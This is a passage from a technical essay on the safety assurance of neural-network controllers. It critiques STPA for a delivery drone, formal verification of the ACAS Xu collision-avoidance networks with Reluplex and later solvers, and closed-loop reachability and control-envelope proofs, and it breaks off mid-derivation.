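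They also searched for loss scenarios by experiment instead of by reasoning about the control structure. In a perturbation test, engineers disturb the system in a controlled way and record when it fails. The method includes eight disturbances: noise, blockage and delay in the sensors, lag and noise in the motors, and wind, fog and moving obstacles around the drone. Testing every combination at five levels each would require 390,625 conditions, or nearly eight million flights at 20 per condition. The team reported six conditions, which differ only in wind and the number of trees.

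Finally, they fed the hazards they found back into training. If the drone fails in wind, engineers can add gradually stronger wind to its training and penalise the behaviour that led to the failures. They repeat the retraining and analysis until the network meets the safety criteria. Until then, they use the test results to limit the conditions in which the drone may fly.

Separate phases make testing easier, but testing each one alone can miss what happens between them. A drone that leaves open air at full speed may reach the first tree in a state the avoidance test never sets up. Leveson and Thomas object to older methods on similar grounds, because a part may behave differently in isolation than it does within the whole.

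Analysts may also be able to draw a control structure for a network they can't inspect, because they only need to know what commands a controller can give and what information it receives. Leveson and Thomas include pilots and air traffic controllers in their diagrams, though nobody can inspect a pilot's decision rules. A diagram of this drone would have shown that none of its listed sensors measures wind, so it can only infer the wind from its own motion. Missing feedback is one of the standard causes that analysts look for in STPA, so the diagram would have drawn their attention to wind before any test flight.

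### Twenty flights per condition

The team published results for the avoidance phase only. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the highest failure rate compatible with their observations at 95 percent confidence.

| Trees | Wind | Successful flights | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 20 of 20 (100%) | 14% |
| One | 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 (100%) | 14% |
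| One | 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 (95%) | 22% |
| One | 9 m/s | 11 of 20 (55%) | 65% |
| One | 18 m/s | 8 of 20 (40%) | 78% |
| Three, close together | None | 18 of 20 (90%) | 28% |

The drop between 4.5 and 9 metres per second is too large to attribute to chance, so the test found a real weakness. But the difference between two failures with three trees and none with one tree could easily be luck, and so could the difference between 11 successes and 8.

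Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to evasive action that was sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong in the wind. This identifies the unsafe control action but not its cause. The network might have estimated the drone's drift wrongly, or it might have responded correctly to a gust that the motors could not overcome, and each problem would need a different remedy. The team acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures but have only a limited understanding of the causes.

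They nevertheless concluded that the drone is "safe for deployment" in conditions that closely match its baseline training, with obstacles that don't vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. This conflicts with their own results. With one tree and no wind, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, and the team still counted the flights as successes because no loss followed. But the minimum separation is the safety constraint, and breaking it is the hazard. They describe STPA as a worst-case method, so a near miss in still air has to count against the drone. They don't report how many of the 20 flights came too close, or by how much. If they had scored flights by the constraint, the success rate in still air would have been below 100 percent, possibly far below.

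Twenty successes would be weak evidence even if the drone had kept its distance. A drone that fails at one tree in seven still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 20 in a row. Suppose a delivery takes the drone past 50 trees, and the operator accepts one failed delivery in a thousand. The drone must then fail at no more than about one tree in 50,000, and demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence takes about 150,000 flights past a tree without a failure. A simulator could run these flights, but at 200 time steps each they would take 30 million steps, one and a half times as many as the training.

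The approved conditions also exclude most of the mission, since trees in a forest vary in size. Because the drone has no wind sensor, someone would have to measure wind speed and keep the drone on the ground when the wind exceeds 4.5 metres per second.

The team responded to the problems they found by adding training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and changing the reward function to penalise the drone for coming too close. They left out the results for lack of space, so the published work doesn't show that feeding hazards back into training made this drone any safer. A penalty in the reward is also weaker than a constraint, because training can still favour coming too close if the drone gains more reward elsewhere, for instance by arriving sooner.

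### From unsafe control actions to properties

The drone's four unsafe control actions don't specify how close, how late or how weak, so engineers must add numbers before they can check them. For example, a drone 0.2 metres wide might fly straight at a trunk 0.4 metres thick at 5 metres per second. It has to move 0.55 metres sideways, which is the sum of half the trunk's thickness, half the drone's width and the separation of 0.25 metres. If it accelerates sideways at 4 metres per second squared, this takes 0.52 seconds. With another 0.1 seconds to react, it travels 3.1 metres forward. It has to finish before its front comes within 0.25 metres of the bark, so it must begin when its centre is about 3.5 metres from the bark. If the wind cancels half its sideways acceleration, this distance increases to 4.6 metres. At 15 metres per second in still air, it is 9.7 metres.

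With numbers like these, each unsafe control action can become a candidate property. The table's limits of 10 metres and 1 metre per second squared are also only illustrative.

| Unsafe control action | Candidate property | What engineers could prove | What they would have to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No avoidance near an obstacle | At 5 m/s, every scanner reading with a trunk in the drone's path within 3.5 m produces a sideways command of at least 4 m/s² | The network's output for every such reading | Whether the scanner detects the trunk |
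| Avoidance without an obstacle | If the scanner shows nothing within 10 m, the sideways command stays below 1 m/s² | The network's output for every such reading | Whether rain or loose leaves cause false readings |
| Avoidance too late | The drone begins to move sideways within 0.1 s of a trunk in its path coming within 3.5 m | That the software's computing time stays within its share of the 0.1 s | Delays in the actual scanner and motors |
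| Avoidance too weak | The drone stays at least 0.25 m from every obstacle throughout the flight, in wind of up to 4.5 m/s | That a model of the drone, the network and the wind has this property | Whether the actual drone and wind behave like the model |

The properties on missing and unnecessary avoidance concern only the network. Its input is distances from a laser scanner rather than photographs, so a solver could in principle check every possible reading within a range, as researchers have done for an aircraft's collision-avoidance network. Senczyszyn and colleagues doubt that such methods scale well and leave them to future work.

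Weak avoidance is harder to prove because it depends on the closed loop. The network's commands and the wind both move the drone, which changes the next scanner reading. A proof therefore needs equations for the drone's flight and a limit on the wind. There is no point in attempting a proof for the published network, because the baseline flights are already counterexamples.

### Checking the plan instead of the planner

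In *An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues used the results of an STPA to build a formal model. Most of the team work at the University of Southampton, and Thales funded the project. Their system plans seabed surveys for uncrewed boats, underwater vehicles and aircraft. These vehicles cannot avoid collisions by themselves, so their safety depends on the plans the mission software sends them.

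The team used Event-B, a mathematical language for describing a system by its variables and the events that change them. An invariant is a statement about the variables that must always be true. A guard is a condition that must hold before an event can occur. Event-B's tools generate a list of statements that, if all are proved, ensure that no event can break an invariant.

For the command "generate plan", the team found three hazards. The software might produce a route through a no-go zone, produce no plan at all, or start planning while the operator was still setting the mission's goals. Duration did not apply because the command is a single event. The team wrote a requirement for each hazard and built it into the model. For example, plans that contain no-go zones "shall not be validated and sent to assets", which the model ensures with an invariant and with guards on the events that approve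 and send plans. Another guard blocks planning until the operator has set the goals.

A separate policing function checks the plans. The team specified it first for all plans and all zones together, then for one plan against all zones, and finally for one plan against one zone, using Event-B's proof rules to link each version to the one before. The function doesn't depend on how the planner works, so engineers could replace the planner with a neural network and keep the proof.

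Modelling also exposed problems in the requirements. One draft invariant required a mission's vehicles to have the capabilities it needed at all times after it started. This cannot hold if the operator may withdraw a vehicle halfway through, so the team made it a condition for starting the mission instead. In another model, the team could not prove that plans sent unencrypted remained confidential, because an intruder could read them.

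The team could not express one requirement in Event-B, that the software should process only expected messages in the correct format, so they left it to the programmers. They also translated the model into Python by hand, so the proofs don't cover the code they used in their trial. The no-go hazard refers to waypoints inside a zone, but a boat can cross a sandbank while sailing between two safe waypoints, so the check has to include the lines between them. The proof also doesn't cover sandbanks that the operator never marked.

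A similar function could check the delivery drone's route against a map of trees, but it could not stop the wind from blowing the drone off an approved route. Dghaym and colleagues recognise the equivalent problem at sea. They list deviation from the plan as a hazard, but they also require a vehicle to deviate if it would otherwise run into danger, and they require the mission software to be notified. The drone would need a comparable safeguard that acts in flight, such as a conventional controller that takes over from the network when the drone gets too close to a trunk.

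### The dispute over what STPA finds

According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, using far fewer resources. Independent researchers have been more cautious. Teikari (2014) reviewed fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis, HAZOP and STPA for nuclear plant control systems, and described STPA as very different from the other three.

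Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, tested the claim on a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher analysed it with STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, who had not seen those results, used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and found 21. The team reported 13 hazards in common, 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found. Their detailed list of matches gives 11 for STPA alone, because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards.

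That list contains 30 distinct hazards. STPA missed 8 of them and failure mode analysis missed 11. The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many both missed. STPA found 11 of the 19 hazards that failure mode analysis found, or 58 percent. If STPA found the same share of all the hazards that exist, the 22 it found would be 58 percent of about 38, including eight that neither researcher noticed. The real total is probably higher, since both analyses tend to find the obvious hazards.

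STPA did identify the causes of hazards in more detail, especially delayed or lost signals between components. But only one person applied each method, so some of the differences may come from the people. The study still contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods do, and Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods complemented each other.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA with SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems. The two-armed robot in the study holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. The team used SHARD to look for technical and procedural deviations in the workflow, and STPA to examine what could go wrong between the robot and the people using it. Many of the hazards involved no broken part and came from premature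 actions, poor timing and people misreading the robot's state. SHARD's guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) resemble STPA's types of unsafe control action, so STPA mostly adds attention to who controls what and what they know when they act.

STPA also doesn't provide probabilities, which Dghaym and colleagues list as a limitation. Engineers could use it to identify dangerous steering commands from the runway aid, but not to show that these occur less than once in a billion flight hours, as aviation rules require. Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA also has no step for ranking hazards by risk. Analysts can still rank unsafe control actions by the losses they lead to, and engineers working on air taxis have added their own ranking step.

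Leveson and Thomas reply that only random failures can be given a probability, and that software and people don't fail at random. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

This is a good reason to distrust a figure that assumes the design is correct, but a weaker reason not to measure failure rates at all. The drone's network does not change after training, but the wind and the trees differ from flight to flight, so engineers can estimate how often it fails. An operator needs to know that it failed in nearly half the flights in wind of 9 metres per second. Engineers can use STPA to identify which failures to count, then run tests to measure their rates.

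Analysts also can't prove that an STPA is complete. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories of unsafe control action "provably complete", but that doesn't guarantee that analysts will think of every hazard, context or cause. The drone's table has entries in all four categories but omits turning back too soon.

In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in them. With it, a reviewer could notice that nobody had considered a delayed signal from the drone's laser scanner. The structure would help less with the hiker, because the scenarios start from hazards that mention only the environment and other aircraft.

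## A collision-avoidance network checked against ten properties

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. The neural networks in one of its prototypes are the best-known networks that researchers have checked with a solver over whole ranges of inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents ten properties for these networks and a solver to check them. The solver could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, and researchers still use the ten properties to compare solvers.

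### Forty-five networks in place of a table

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which engineers developed after a series of mid-air collisions. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers treat an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty. A computer works out in advance which advisory best balances the risk of a collision against the nuisance of an unnecessary alert. For the unmanned version, ACAS Xu, the results fill a table of more than 2 gigabytes. In flight, the software looks up the advisory for the current situation in this table.

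Two gigabytes may be too much for certified avionics hardware. Engineers therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores, and later replaced it with 45 smaller networks to make each lookup faster. Together these take up less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and receives five numbers:

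- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed

The network then outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

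These networks are much better specified than a camera network, because someone has computed an answer for every situation in the table. But they also produce scores for situations between the table's entries. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could still miss a wrong advisory between the tested points.

### From "no collision" to ten properties

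People expect the drone not to hit other aircraft. Aviation analysts usually express this as a limit on near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A solver can't check this limit on the network alone, because the limit concerns two aircraft moving over time and the network only turns five numbers into five scores. Katz and colleagues therefore checked whether the scores make sense in particular situations. They checked for unnecessary turns, stray advisories inside a region where one advisory should apply, and strong turns while the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time.

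The table lists the ten properties with the results from 2017. "Failed" means that the solver found a counterexample.

| | Situation | Required output | Result, by number of networks | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear of conflict does not have the worst score | 1 proved, 35 failed | 23 hours |
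| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not clear of conflict | 42 proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone | Not clear of conflict | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | 1 proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
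| 8 | Large vertical separation after a "weak left" | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 failed | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a "weak right" | Strong left | 1 proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 proved | 5.5 hours |

Behind each description is a set of numerical bounds. The property for an intruder straight ahead (number 3) reads as follows, with distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians:

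If 1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06, the relative heading ≥ 3.10, the drone's speed ≥ 980 and the intruder's speed ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The property for a distant, slow intruder (number 1) reads:

If distance ≥ 55,947.691, drone's speed ≥ 1,145 and intruder's speed ≤ 60, then clear of conflict scores at most 1,500.

### What the bounds cover

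Katz and colleagues do not explain where these numbers came from. The distant-intruder property requires the drone to fly at 1,145 feet per second or more and the intruder at 60 or less. Other properties let the drone fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 1,200, so the bounds mark exactly the top 5 percent of the drone's range and the bottom 5 percent of the intruder's. Somebody seems to have picked a corner of the network's input range instead of asking which encounters matter. The drone is flying faster than sound travels at sea level, while the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and moving at no more than 66 kilometres an hour.

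The head-on property covers only encounters in which the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. Even if the drone starts a strong turn immediately, it moves only about 22 feet sideways in that time. To open a gap of 500 feet, it would have to start turning about 4.4 seconds before they meet, when the aircraft are about 8,600 feet apart. A network can therefore satisfy this property and still advise the drone too late to prevent a near mid-air collision. The property for an intruder approaching from the left covers distances of 250 to 400 feet, which are inside the 500-foot limit.

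These properties work better as sanity checks. Engineers would learn much more from a counterexample than from a proof, because a network that outputs "clear of conflict" a second before a head-on collision is obviously defective. An analyst using STPA would have started from an unsafe control action, such as giving no turn advisory when the aircraft will pass within 500 feet of each other. Working out the context for that action would have led to a bound closer to 8,600 feet than to 1,800.

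The head-on property also leaves out most head-on encounters. It requires both aircraft to be faster than a cruising airliner, so it doesn't cover two small drones at 150 feet per second. The intruder's heading may differ from exactly head-on by up to 2.4 degrees to one side, but not to the other, because the network represents those headings as negative angles, which are outside the property's bounds. The property covers about one part in 40 million of the input range by volume. Volume is a poor measure of risk, since the aircraft are far apart in most of that range, but the figure shows how little of it ten such properties can cover.

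The property may demand too much in other respects. It applies to most of the networks that handle encounters in which the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another 40 seconds. The aircraft will pass each other within one second, while they are still separated, so "clear of conflict" could be the right answer.

Property 9 is closer to what a drone operator would care about. Both aircraft fly at no more than 150 feet per second and are 2,000 to 7,000 feet apart, so the turn has at least six seconds to take effect.

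### How a solver proves a property

The solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input within the given bounds that makes the network's output violate the requirement. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

The search is difficult because each neuron can behave in two ways. It computes a weighted sum and passes it through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we knew which neurons had positive sums, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 neurons with two possible behaviors each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

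A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a controller sets a vehicle's braking b, in metres per second squared, from the distance d to an obstacle in metres:

b = max(0, 5 − d) − 0.5 · max(0, 2 − d)

The property is that b ≥ 2.5 for every distance from 0 to 3 metres.

The solver first bounds each neuron's input. Over this range, 5 − d lies between 2 and 5, so that neuron is always on and the solver can replace it with 5 − d. The other input, 2 − d, lies between −1 and 2, so that neuron may be on or off. Taking the worst value of each neuron separately gives b ≥ 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. This is below 2.5, so the bound is inconclusive and the solver splits the problem in two.

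| Distance | Second neuron | Braking | Lowest value | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 m | On | 5 − d − 0.5(2 − d) = 4 − 0.5d | 3, at d = 2 | Holds |
| 2 to 3 m | Off | 5 − d | 2, at d = 3 | Fails |

The counterexample is d = 3, where b = 2. The controller violates the property at every distance above 2.5 metres. The engineers now have to decide whether braking at 2 is enough when the obstacle is three metres away, or retrain the controller.

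With 300 neurons, the solver has to avoid most of the splits. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It represents each neuron by two variables, its values before and after the ReLU, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It then fixes the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a neuron only after fixing it five times. Splits also tighten the bounds on other neurons, which may then be always on or always off, like the first neuron in the example. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons settled the rest.

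Newer tools get better bounds before they split. The first estimate in the example, b ≥ 1, was too low because it combined the value of one neuron at d = 3 with the value of the other at d = 0. A tool can instead bound the second neuron by a straight line. Between 0 and 3 metres, max(0, 2 − d) never exceeds 2 − 2d/3, so

b ≥ 5 − d − 0.5(2 − 2d/3) = 4 − 2d/3 ≥ 2

If the engineers had required b ≥ 1.5, this line would have proved it without a split. The tool α,β-CROWN computes such lines for whole networks on a graphics processor and splits the problem only where the lines are too loose.

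### What the first proofs found

Before 2017, general-purpose solvers were of little use for networks of this size. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two solved none, and the best solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

The ten properties took much longer to check. Testing each property on every network it applied to gave 171 cases. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on 5. It took about 50 hours to prove that one network outputs "clear of conflict" for a sufficiently distant intruder.

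Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, which could give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder was distant. The team later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and the property applied only where that advisory had been a turn. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already pointed to the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

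Both decisions may be right, but the solver could not have made either. For property 2, the engineers kept the behaviour and dropped the requirement. Dropping a requirement is sometimes the correct outcome of validation, but it is also an easy way to make any network pass. A reviewer should therefore ask why continuing a turn away from an aircraft 17 kilometres off is harmless, and whether it remains harmless with a third aircraft nearby.

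The team also tested whether small changes to the inputs could change the advisory, using five input points on one network. At two of the points, a change of δ = 0.05 was enough. At the other three, Reluplex proved that no change of up to δ = 0.1 could alter the advisory. One of these proofs took four hours. Katz and colleagues expect engineers to set the acceptable limit for each point individually, and the engineers would have to justify each limit on grounds other than the mathematics.

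Reluplex's proofs could be wrong because it rounds numbers as it calculates, which is far faster than exact arithmetic. The team measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Faster solvers and larger networks

Developers of these tools have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for thirteen tools. The ACAS Xu part had 186 cases, somewhat more than in 2017, because the organisers applied the first four properties to all 45 networks. Each tool had 116 seconds per case.

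Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all 186 cases. The properties held in 139 and failed in 47. If the verdicts from 2017 stand, the extra cases and the five that had timed out account for 9 of the proofs and 11 of the counterexamples. A proof that once took 50 hours now takes less than two minutes because of better methods and hardware.

In a safety case, a correct answer matters more than a fast one. On the ACAS Xu cases alone, three other tools lost points for wrong or unusable answers. SobolBox samples the network's inputs and searches for extreme outputs, which can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. It still reported that the property held in 115 cases, and it lost no points there because, under the rules, a tool loses points for such a verdict only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. A certification authority would need to know both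 the verdict and how the tool reached it.

Established tools have had errors too. Marabou, a solver from some of the researchers behind Reluplex, came second in 2023. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the α,β-CROWN team found a fault in the version that competed. On one set of image networks, a commercial optimiser that Marabou relied on could report that no counterexample existed when one was expected. A sensible remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require tools to output their proofs in a form that a separate program could check. The case for this grew stronger in 2026, when Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second overall.

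Results on larger networks are mixed. The table shows how many cases the best tool settled, either by proof or by counterexample.

| Network | Weights and other parameters | Inputs that vary | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components (Collins Aerospace) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generator of road images with a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
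| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of inputs seems to matter at least as much as the size of the network. However, the rows are not a fair comparison of difficulty, because the people who proposed each set of cases chose how hard to make it, and those who proposed the photograph cases had removed the ones that a basic method could prove.

For photographs, the tools check only whether small changes to the pixels can alter the label. Developers can train a network so that its labels are easier to guarantee, but this makes it less accurate. One such network labels 83.5 percent of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could guarantee the correct label for only 66 percent when each pixel may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the two figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent. These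 error rates are too high for a pedestrian detector.

### An aircraft that did not turn away

In *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev examined a network from Boeing. Cofer (2023) summarises the findings in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. When the drone and the intruder fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the drone always turns away, as the team expected. But when the intruder comes towards the drone and the two are at the minimum distance, the drone does not turn away.

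Testing can easily miss this behaviour, because the network turns away correctly in one dangerous situation and testers might reasonably expect the same in another. The slides list improving reinforcement learning results among the study's questions, which suggests that the cause may lie in training. If simulated encounters end when the aircraft reach the minimum distance, training contains few examples of what to do at that point.

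The counterexample alone does not show how serious the defect is. An aircraft that always begins its turn much earlier may rarely reach the minimum distance with an intruder still approaching. It could still do so if the intruder turned towards it unexpectedly or the sensors detected the intruder late. The engineers would need a proof for the whole flight, or at least simulations of it, to find out which encounters lead to this state.

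Cofer also describes a safeguard that works even if no one has listed the right property. In a demonstration with a test aircraft and an intruder, a conventional backup planner ran alongside the network. Monitoring software predicted the intruder's path and the path the aircraft would take under each plan, assessed the separation, and chose which plan to follow. The team also tested it with an intentionally defective network. Such a monitor could catch a missing turn whatever the cause, provided it predicts far enough ahead. In the head-on encounter above, predicting only one second ahead would be too late for the backup planner as well.

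### From a proof to an assurance argument

A certification authority needs an argument that connects a solver's output to the safety of the aircraft. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau and colleagues propose templates for such arguments, called assurance case patterns, and apply them to ACAS Xu. The templates link evidence developers produce while building a network to the objectives of the planned joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. They worked from an unfinished draft of the standard and present the result as their own interpretation, so parts may have to change.

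The head-on property shows why a proof needs an argument around it. The breakdown below is an illustration and not the team's own.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The property describes what safety requires | Hazard analysis, and a calculation of when the turn must begin | The bounds start too late or leave out slower aircraft |
| The network has the property | The solver's proof | The solver has a fault or rounds a number the wrong way |
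| The aircraft's computer runs the same network | Tests on the installed hardware | Different arithmetic changes a close decision |
| The five inputs are accurate enough | Sensor tests | The intruder is nearer than the reported distance |
| Following the advisories keeps the aircraft apart | Simulation, or a proof that includes their motion | The drone turns late, or the intruder turns too |

The proof is unusually strong evidence, but only for the claim about the network. The argument as a whole is no stronger than the evidence for the bounds, which is missing here.

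An authority would also want to know that the network does nothing harmful outside the listed situations. Cofer thinks networks with a small number of well-defined numerical inputs could eventually support functions up to level A, if developers follow a full learning assurance process and justify the absence of unintended behaviour. The ten properties do not provide that justification, because they cover so little of the input range.

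One of the alternatives he lists would suit ACAS Xu well. Engineers could round every input to the nearest point in the training data, so that the network never handles a situation between two points. If the original table stores five scores of 4 bytes each per situation, a 2-gigabyte table covers about 100 million situations. A computer that evaluates a million of them per second could compare the networks with the entire table in less than two minutes. The drone would lose the smoother behaviour between points that, according to Katz and colleagues, sometimes makes the network better than the table. But the engineers would know every situation in which the network and the table disagree, and could concentrate on checking whether the table keeps aircraft apart.

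## Deriving a controller's requirements from a proof that no collision occurs

Engineers could know every situation in which the ACAS Xu networks and their table disagree and still not know whether the drone stays clear of other aircraft, because a collision results from many advisories in a row. Each advisory turns the drone, which changes the distances and angles the network receives a second later, and the next advisory may undo the first. Each of the ten properties constrains a single output, so a network can satisfy all ten and still steer the drone into an intruder. To rule out a collision, engineers have to analyse the closed loop of network and aircraft.

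Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the original networks under favourable assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from collisions. They divided all the ways two aircraft can be within 500 feet of each other into about 1.27 million groups, and calculated where the aircraft in each group must have been one second earlier. Then they ran the networks on rounded values of those earlier positions, headings and speeds to check whether the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision. If so, they went back another second, and continued until no earlier state passed this check or the intruder was out of range.

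The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred with the original networks, without rounding. In one encounter, the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back. In another, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These two angles are the same direction, but they are opposite extremes of the network's input.

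In a third case, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, at 60,760 feet, and a slow drone still collides. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or an extra "do not turn" advisory. The existing range is probably long enough. The fastest intruder needs at least 46 seconds to arrive, and a drone that turns strongly for 30 seconds ends up about 1,900 feet to the side of its old course, even at 100 feet per second, the lowest speed they considered.

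Random simulation rarely finds these cases. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were approaching each other's altitude, there was about one collision in 21 million encounters.

Bak and Tran also obtained a proof, but only for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than an airliner cruises. The proof applies to networks whose inputs have been rounded, and it rules out collisions only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot width of the collision zone in half a second, so a collision could in principle occur between two checks and go undetected.

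### Calculating every state the aircraft can reach

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, worked forwards instead and covered every instant rather than one per second. Their method, reachability analysis, follows whole sets of states at once. It starts with a box, which is a range for each variable, such as the intruder's position and heading. For each second of flight, one tool calculates a larger box certain to contain every state the aircraft can reach in that time. Another tool calculates which advisories the network could give for the states in the box. If there are several, the analysis follows each one. If no box touches the collision zone, no flight that began in the first box can end in a collision.

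The boxes also contain states that no aircraft can reach, and these can cause false alarms. Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second and decides once a second whether to brake. It brakes at 5 metres per second squared when the gap is 22 metres or less, and otherwise keeps its speed. If it starts 30 to 34 metres away, the gap after one second is 20 to 24 metres, so both decisions are possible. The analysis applies each decision to the whole box. If the vehicle keeps its speed, the calculated gap shrinks to 10 to 14 metres after another second. Braking then takes 10 metres, which leaves a gap of 0 to 4 metres, so the analysis cannot rule out a collision. But only vehicles more than 22 metres away keep their speed, and they stop with at least 2 metres to spare. Splitting the starting box at 32 metres and analysing each half separately removes the false alarm.

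Clavière and colleagues divided the starting states into 198,764 boxes. When they could not prove a box safe, they split it into eight smaller ones, up to two times. They assumed that the drone first detects the intruder at 8,000 feet, that the intruder never turns, and that the two aircraft stay at the same altitude and fly at exactly 700 and 600 feet per second. After about 12 days on a 24-core computer, they had proved that no collision occurs from 90.3 percent of the starting states.

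The other 9.7 percent may be safe too. In most of the difficult cases, the intruder approached from the front left or front right, where the proofs covered only about 75 percent of the states. Some of these cases may remain unproved because the published algorithm accepts a box only if the encounter ends within 20 seconds. But an intruder that appears almost directly to one side, on a course converging at 20 degrees, takes about a minute to cross the 8,000-foot circle if neither aircraft turns.

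Clavière and colleagues suggest switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state that hasn't been proved safe. This is a good use of a partial proof, but it works only at the speeds they analysed. The proof does not cover the collisions that Bak and Tran found, which mostly involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. Dividing each aircraft's speed range into just ten bands would multiply the number of starting boxes by 100, and at the same rate the calculation would take more than three years.

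*Closing the Loop* (2026) improves how such tools divide the problem by using branch-and-bound, which splits only the cases a first estimate leaves undecided. Its model of the system also includes disturbances, but the analysis still covers a fixed number of time steps. That limit can be acceptable for an encounter between aircraft, because the encounter ends, but a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts.

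### Deriving a safe envelope

Alternatively, engineers can first prove which commands are safe, then require the network to issue only those. They call the set of safe commands a control envelope. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) points out that a proof about an envelope covers a whole family of controllers.

For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, the envelope follows from its stopping distance. Let v be its speed, B its braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration and T the longest time between two decisions. Suppose the controller accelerates at A. In the worst case it cannot change its mind for T seconds. In that time the vehicle travels vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. Braking from that speed takes another (v + AT)²/2B. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the shortest gap at which full acceleration is safe:

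v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

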